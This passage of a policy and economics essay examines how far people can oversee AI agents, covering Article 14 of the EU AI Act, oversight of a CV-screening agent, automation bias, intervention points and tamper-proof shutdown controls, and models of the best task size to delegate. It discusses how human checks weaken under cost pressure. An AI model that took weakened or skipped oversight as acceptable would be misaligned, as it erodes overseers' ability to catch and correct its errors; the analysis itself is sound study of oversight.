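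On the day the Forum met, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for "meaningful human oversight", according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). They wanted stronger safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Their advice isn't law, but it covers reversibility, which Article 14 addresses only through the power to reverse an output.

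### An agent that screens job applicants

The Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. An employer that adapts a general agent for screening may also take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the agent's intended purpose.

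Suppose an agent screens 2,000 applications, rejects 1,800 and passes on 200. A recruiter needs three minutes to judge one application properly. She could oversee the agent in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the recruiter does | Her time | Fit with Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of each decision | Reads every application and confirms or changes the result | 100 hours | Satisfies it if she really judges each case; more than the text demands |
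| Review of batches | Reads ten rejections from each batch of 100 applications before any go out, and can reopen the batch | 10 hours, plus any reopened batches | Plausibly satisfies it |
| Monitoring with a stop button | Watches totals and alerts while the agent sends rejections at once | A few hours | Probably fails, mainly on paragraph 4(d) |

Reviewing each decision takes as long as screening by hand, so the recruiter will be under cost pressure to spend less time on each. At ten seconds per application, she would sign off on every decision in under six hours but provide very little oversight.

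Batch review misses many individual errors. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, that makes 90, and her sample of 200 would contain about ten of them. If she then rechecked every batch whose sample contained an error, she would reread about eight of the 20. This would take 42 hours in total and correct about 42 wrong rejections, assuming she recognises each one. Reading all the rejections would take 90 hours and correct all 90, so either method corrects about one an hour.

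Batch review has an advantage when errors share a cause. If the agent marks down people with career gaps, each rejection may look reasonable alone, as the summaries did in the loan experiment that tested MONA, and a recruiter who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern. With a batch, the recruiter could find the problem by comparing rejection rates for applicants with and without gaps, then correct the instruction and rerun every application.

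A stop button provides only one of the overseer's powers. The recruiter could stop the agent after noticing a fault, but by then it would already have told some applicants that they had failed. The employer could easily improve this by holding rejections for three days and letting her open and change any of them. It is unclear whether she would then have to open a minimum number. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has ruled on these readings, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

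### When reviewers defer to the system

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's advice or override it in the wrong cases. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and can be blamed for its failures instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

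Evidence from newer tools supports Green's first point, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Article 14's warning about automation bias is a weak answer, because people who know about the bias may still be subject to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the hiring example, the employer sets the recruiter's quota, and a quota of six applications a minute would lead the recruiter to defer to the AI whatever warnings the provider's manual contained.

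The strongest reply is that the Act requires effective oversight, so a reviewer who approves everything shouldn't count, but regulators would have to measure effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For example, an auditor could plant 50 wrong rejections among the recruiter's files, without sending them to real applicants, and count how many she catches. A checklist would favour approving each decision, because that leaves a neat record, while the experiment would favour whatever size of review catches the most errors. Green similarly wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

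The Commission's draft also partly addresses Green's second point. Adding a reviewer doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, so the provider still has to meet the Act's other requirements for such systems. But the reviewer could take the blame for a decision she had ten seconds to make.

There are also reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. A rejected applicant may need someone with the authority to reconsider the case, and a recruiter can do that even if she is poor at finding mistakes unprompted. This is a good reason to keep people available for appeals, but little reason to have them approve every decision in advance.

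### Intervention points or approval of every action

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out AI safety research priorities agreed at an international meeting in May. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, the last of which is human oversight. That principle starts from the claim that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people can't approve each one.

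The report recommends that people make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help check it. The report cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. A related principle requires shutdown controls that the agent can't tamper with.

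In a job like the billing migration, the programmer would have time to approve each action but probably not the attention to review it, so the claim that people can't approve each action is too strong if taken literally. With thousands of agents, even clicking to approve every action would take too long.

Intervention points define task size by events instead of hours. The programmer might have to decide only twice in forty hours, once before the agent changes live invoices and once before it deletes the old database. Between those decisions, the agent could work for as long as it was able. This protects her against the worst actions, but the agent would never stop to ask her about a choice like how to round refunds.

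The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is sensible if someone independent judges their reliability. If the company that saves money by removing a check also decides when an agent is reliable enough, the requirements give little protection against pressure to cut costs.

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy advised against rules that require approval of every action because, as Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* summarises it, they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. But Anthropic sells the agents and benefits when customers let them work for longer. The Singapore report isn't fully independent support, because its contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and some of its evidence on approval fatigue comes from those companies. Still, independent surveys also find that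 users skim or approve by default, so the advice is probably right about prompts for routine actions.

The law need not leave the frequency of checks to vendors. Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users want. Lawmakers could require a person's decision before certain events, as the biometric rule does, without requiring one before every action. In the billing migration, complying with a rule on permanent deletion of data would take the programmer a few minutes. Complying with a similar rule on job rejections would take the recruiter up to 90 hours, so an employer would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption.

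## What each task size costs, and whether a middle size lasts

An employer would ask to be exempt from reviewing every rejected applicant because the reviews take time. Time also limits how the billing programmer divides her migration, even though no law covers it. Delegating the whole job at once seemed to take the least of her time when judged only by the number of handovers, T/h. That count left out failed pieces and the extra reading that long results need, and a formula that includes both gives a different answer.

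### The migration's cost at each size

Let T be the length of the job and h the length of each piece, both in hours of skilled human work. Each handover takes the programmer a fixed time s to write the instruction and open the result. Checking takes her a further share v of the piece's length. If the agent gets a piece right with probability P(h), the piece needs 1/P(h) attempts on average, so her total time is

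(T/h) × (s + v·h) / P(h).

The example uses Ord's constant-hazard curve for P(h), 0.5^(h/T50), where T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. The migration is forty hours long. Suppose s is fifteen minutes, she spends 10% of a piece's length checking it (24 minutes for a four-hour module), and T50 is eight hours. That is between the two or three hours that OpenAI's October success rates suggest for research tasks and the horizon of about a work week in METR's latest tests.

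| Size of each piece | Chance a piece is right | Her time if nothing failed | Her time with failures redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 44 hours | 45 hours |
| 1 hour | 92% | 14 hours | 15 hours |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6.5 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 5.3 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 25% | 4.6 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 40 hours | 3% | 4.3 hours | 136 hours |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured s and v for such a job. The formula also assumes that her checks catch every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Both assumptions make it underestimate the cost of delegation.

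Doing the migration by hand would take her forty hours, so delegating takes longer at both the smallest and largest sizes in the table. If she delegates the whole job at once, she needs 32 attempts on average and spends over four hours on each. Her time is lowest at about 4.3 hours per piece, close to one module. Any size from three to six hours keeps her time within 4% of the minimum, so she can divide the work wherever the program divides naturally.

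The best task size doesn't depend on the length of the project. A 400-hour migration would also go best in pieces of about 4.3 hours, and she would have ten times as many.

### How far the best size moves

The minimum moves when the assumptions change, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Best size | Her time at that size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 hours | 9.2 hours |
| A handover takes 5 minutes | 2.7 hours | 6.6 hours |
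| The hazard falls (k = 0.6) | 5.2 hours | 10.1 hours |
| The horizon is 16 hours | 6.4 hours | 7.3 hours |
| The horizon is 40 hours | 10.8 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Checking is free (v = 0) | 11.5 hours | 2.4 hours |

Quicker handovers favour smaller pieces. If a tool drafted her instructions and laid out the results clearly, she could usefully check more often. Longer horizons favour larger pieces, but the best size grows more slowly than the horizon, and a horizon five times as long makes it only two and a half times as large. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, the best size would still reach about 16 hours within a year.

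As the horizon grows, handing over too much also wastes less of her time. With an eight-hour horizon, handing over the whole migration takes 127 more hours of her time than using the best task size. With a 160-hour horizon, the best size would be about 23 hours, and handing over everything would take only nine more minutes of her time. The middle size would still be slightly better, but she would have almost no reason to choose it.

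Reducing checking time to zero has the largest effect. It saves her about seven of her nine hours, and the whole migration would become the best piece to delegate once the horizon reached about 28 hours. With 10% checking, that would take a horizon of about 470 hours.

### One check at the end of a chain

Economists have studied free checking in a more general form. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have an AI do it and review the result, or let the AI pass its result straight to the next AI step. They call a run of AI steps with one human review at the end a chain. Its expected human time is

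t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the time needed to prompt the AI and review the last step, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. Adding a step to the chain adds nothing to the review, but it lowers the chance that the chain as a whole succeeds.

This can make it worthwhile to give the AI a step that a person does better. Suppose part of the migration has three steps: exporting the customer records, matching duplicates and loading the result. The programmer takes 15 minutes to prompt the AI and review its work, however many steps it has done. The AI gets the export and the load right 95% of the time and the matching 90%. Matching the duplicates takes her 12 minutes by hand and would take almost 17 if she gave the AI that step alone. But if she does it by hand, she has to prompt and review the export and the load separately, and the three steps take her 44 minutes. If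 the AI does all three together, they take 18.

One hard step can ruin this saving. If the AI matched duplicates correctly only 30% of the time, the chain would take 55 minutes. Peyman Shahidi, a researcher who helped build the model, makes the same point to Burnham in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*.

The order of the steps also affects how long a job takes. In one of the model's examples, each step takes 5 units of time by hand or 1 unit to manage with AI. The AI always succeeds at half the steps and only 10% of the time at the rest. If easy and hard steps alternate, a ten-step job takes 30 units. If all the easy steps come first, the AI can do them as one chain that is managed once, and the job takes 26. Similarly, a lecturer can hand over a block of preparation, but a tutor's preparation is mixed in with a student's questions.

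The model also predicts that task size can change abruptly. In another example, a short expert step that is hard for AI is followed by a long routine step that is easy for it. AI quality is measured from 0 to 1. Below 0.25, total cost is lowest when people do both steps by hand. From 0.25 it is lowest when the AI does only the routine step, and from about 0.77 when the AI does both. The total cost falls from 18 to about 12.5 over the first two stages and then drops towards 2. An organisation could therefore keep the same task size through several AI model releases and then change it all at once.

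At a quality of 0.77, however, the AI gets the expert step right only about one time in five. Handing it over saves money because a lower-paid worker can manage the chain and retry until the result is right. That worker has to recognise a wrong result without being able to do the expert step, and the model assumes she always succeeds. In the migration, someone who looked only at the loaded tables might not notice that the AI had merged two customers with the same name.

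To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the O\*NET list of tasks with human ratings of what AI can help with and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They found that the steps AI performs tend to come in unbroken runs. Occupations use AI for fewer of the steps it can help with when those steps are scattered, even when the total share of such steps is the same. AI is also more likely to perform similar steps in occupations where it performs the neighbouring ones. These results fit the model, but the order of steps in each occupation was generated by GPT. The data also don't show whether people checked only the end of each run, which matters most for task size.

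### What the agent's own work costs

The discussion so far has covered only human time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined what an agent costs per hour of human-equivalent work. He started from a METR chart showing that each model's time horizon grows quickly at first and then levels off as METR lets the model spend more on a task. For each model, Ord found the point where the cost per hour is lowest, which he calls its sweet spot.

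| | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | About $120 |
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its curve levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | About $13 |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 |

METR takes its published horizons from the levelled-off part of each curve, so they describe longer tasks than are economical for that model. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their most economical task lengths. He concludes that practical use will increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

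He warns that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not plot cost against release date, so it gives good evidence that a given model has a cheapest task length but weaker evidence that hourly costs are rising over time.

In the formula, agent costs act like extra checking time. If an hour of agent work costs $13 and an hour of the programmer's time costs $120, each hour of agent work costs as much as six and a half minutes of hers. At those rates, the best task size falls from 4.3 to 3.2 hours. At $120 per agent hour it would fall to 1.5 hours, and at 40 cents it would hardly change. Even at $13, human time would make up about 60% of the cost of a migration done in four-hour pieces.

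Spending at one software company suggests that agents are cheap compared with the people who use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where developers' average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month in nine months. By then, developers were opening about 44 pull requests a month each, so Claude Code cost roughly $19 per pull request, or less than ten minutes of a $120-an-hour engineer's time. This figure excludes other AI tools.

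### Reviewers with twice the work

In June 2025, the same company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that the company reached the goal in the tenth month. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

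The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If average size grew in the same proportion, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
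|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers had thus reduced the formula's v, the share of a piece's length spent checking it.

Whether that was a mistake depends on what the automated reviews caught. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes needed more follow-up fixes than usual. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and are of little use for judging how easy the code will be to maintain. The company measured success by counting merged pull requests, which didn't reflect the change in who was reviewing them.

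Data from other organisations suggest that review depends partly on who submits the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents explain at most part of the difference.

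Slow human stages also limit how much of the extra code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

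Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and later human work, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code and human review contributed equally at some stage, doubling the code would raise that stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This gives companies a strong reason to reduce the human work required. However, developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the number of releases doesn't measure how much each release contained.

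### Forces that push size up

Several factors affect task size. For each, it matters whether the factor makes a middle size best and whether that size stays the same as agents improve.

| Force | Does it create a middle size? | Does that size stay put? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizons | No, they raise the existing one | |
| Automated checks | No, they raise the existing one | |
| Higher wages | No, and they hardly move it | |
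| Competition | No, it rewards larger pieces and fewer checks | |
| Checking cost | Yes, while agents often fail | No, it grows with the horizon |
| Reversible errors | They reinforce it if repairs grow with the piece | No |
| Irreversible errors | They call for a stop before certain actions | Yes, while the action can't be undone |
| Liability | It calls for a check before someone takes responsibility | Only if a rule requires the check |
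| Unclear goals | Yes | Mostly, unless agents ask or learn |
| Loss of skill | Rarely, because people notice it late | No |

Automated checks are likely to increase task size more than longer horizons do, because companies can add them wherever a test or another model can judge the result. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much time and see how AI can take over that work. In software, that work is often review. But automated checks protect larger tasks only against the faults they can recognise.

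Higher wages have little effect on the best task size. A raise makes the programmer's handovers and her checking more expensive in the same proportion, so the best size stays the same if only her time counts. If agent costs count too, at $13 an hour, doubling her wage from $120 to $240 would raise the best size only from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Higher wages also give an employer more reason to automate the checks, which would affect the best size much more.

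Competition strengthens Gwern's case that people who approve each step slow a process down. The programmer's employer could bid less for migrations if she checked less, and a rival that did so first would put pressure on it to do the same. How far firms cut checking depends on whether customers notice bad work. Suppose a firm delivers ten unchecked jobs a month to each client and one in ten has a visible fault. About 65% of its clients would receive at least one faulty job in any given month, and the firm would soon lose business. A client who buys one migration and discovers the rounding error two years later puts no such pressure on the firm to check its work.

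### Forces that hold size down

Checking time favors small pieces only because the agent sometimes fails. If it never failed, the programmer would spend the same 10% of the job on checking at any piece size, and fewer handovers would always be better. There is a best size, 4.3 hours, because each failure wastes the time she spent on that piece. As failures become rarer, the best size grows, and her total time changes less with piece size near it.

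Errors that slip past her checks add to her total time, but their effect on the best task size depends on whether larger pieces take longer to repair. Suppose her checks missed a fifth of all failures and each missed failure took ten hours to repair. Her total time would rise from about 9 hours to 16, but the best size would remain a little over four hours. If repairs took longer for larger pieces, say two and a half hours for every hour in the piece, the best size would fall to about two hours. Repair time could easily grow with size when later modules depend on the faulty one.

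Irreversible errors are different because a check at the end of a piece comes too late. Suppose an agent makes an irreversible error once in every thousand hours of work. With a forty-hour horizon, the migration would take about 43 hours of agent work in four-hour pieces, including retries, and about 80 hours if she handed it over whole. The chance of an irreversible error would be about 4% with four-hour pieces and 8% with the whole task. Smaller pieces therefore help somewhat, but an approval prompt before each deletion would prevent most of the harm at any piece size, so tasks could keep getting larger with that prompt in place.

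Liability gives a company a financial reason to check work, but that reason weakens as the work becomes more reliable. Suppose the programmer's employer owes a client $2,000 for each faulty module. Checking a four-hour module takes her 24 minutes, or $48 at $120 an hour, so the check is worth its cost only while the chance of a fault is above about 2.4%. Under a constant hazard, the chance falls below that once the horizon passes about 114 hours, and it then becomes cheaper for the employer to pay for the occasional faulty module. A legal requirement for a person's decision, such as Article 14's rule on biometric matches, doesn't weaken in this way, because it applies however reliable the system becomes.

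Loss of skill could reduce the best size if the programmer noticed it. If she grew rusty and needed 20% of a piece's length to check it instead of 10%, her best size would fall to 3.2 hours and the migration would take her almost 15 hours. But she might instead keep checking at the same speed and miss more errors. The pieces would then seem to need fewer retries, which would give her a reason to make them larger. Mitchell and colleagues expect this kind of decline. It develops over years, while delegating more saves her time the same week. An employer could protect the skill by having people do some modules by hand, but it would pay for this now and benefit only later.

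If a middle size lasts, the most likely reason is unclear goals. Some failures happen because the agent doesn't know what the programmer wants, and a more capable agent may not know either. For example, an agent can't tell from the code whether her company prefers to round refunds up or down. Suppose an agent never made a technical mistake but guessed one such preference wrong in every forty hours of work, on average. The best task size would then be about nine hours, regardless of the time horizon METR measured for the agent. She would spend 6.4 hours on the migration at that size and 11.5 hours if she handed it over all at once.

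She can raise this limit by making the decisions beforehand. Claude Code's interview command, for instance, asks the user about a migration before the agents start. This works for foreseeable questions, such as how many decimals to keep. Other questions come up only when she sees a result, such as when a monthly report turns out to be correct but useless to the accountants who read it. Agents could also learn her preferences from earlier projects and guess better. For now, auto mode nudges agents to keep working, which probably leads to more wrong guesses per hour and makes shorter tasks worthwhile for anyone who cares about the answers.
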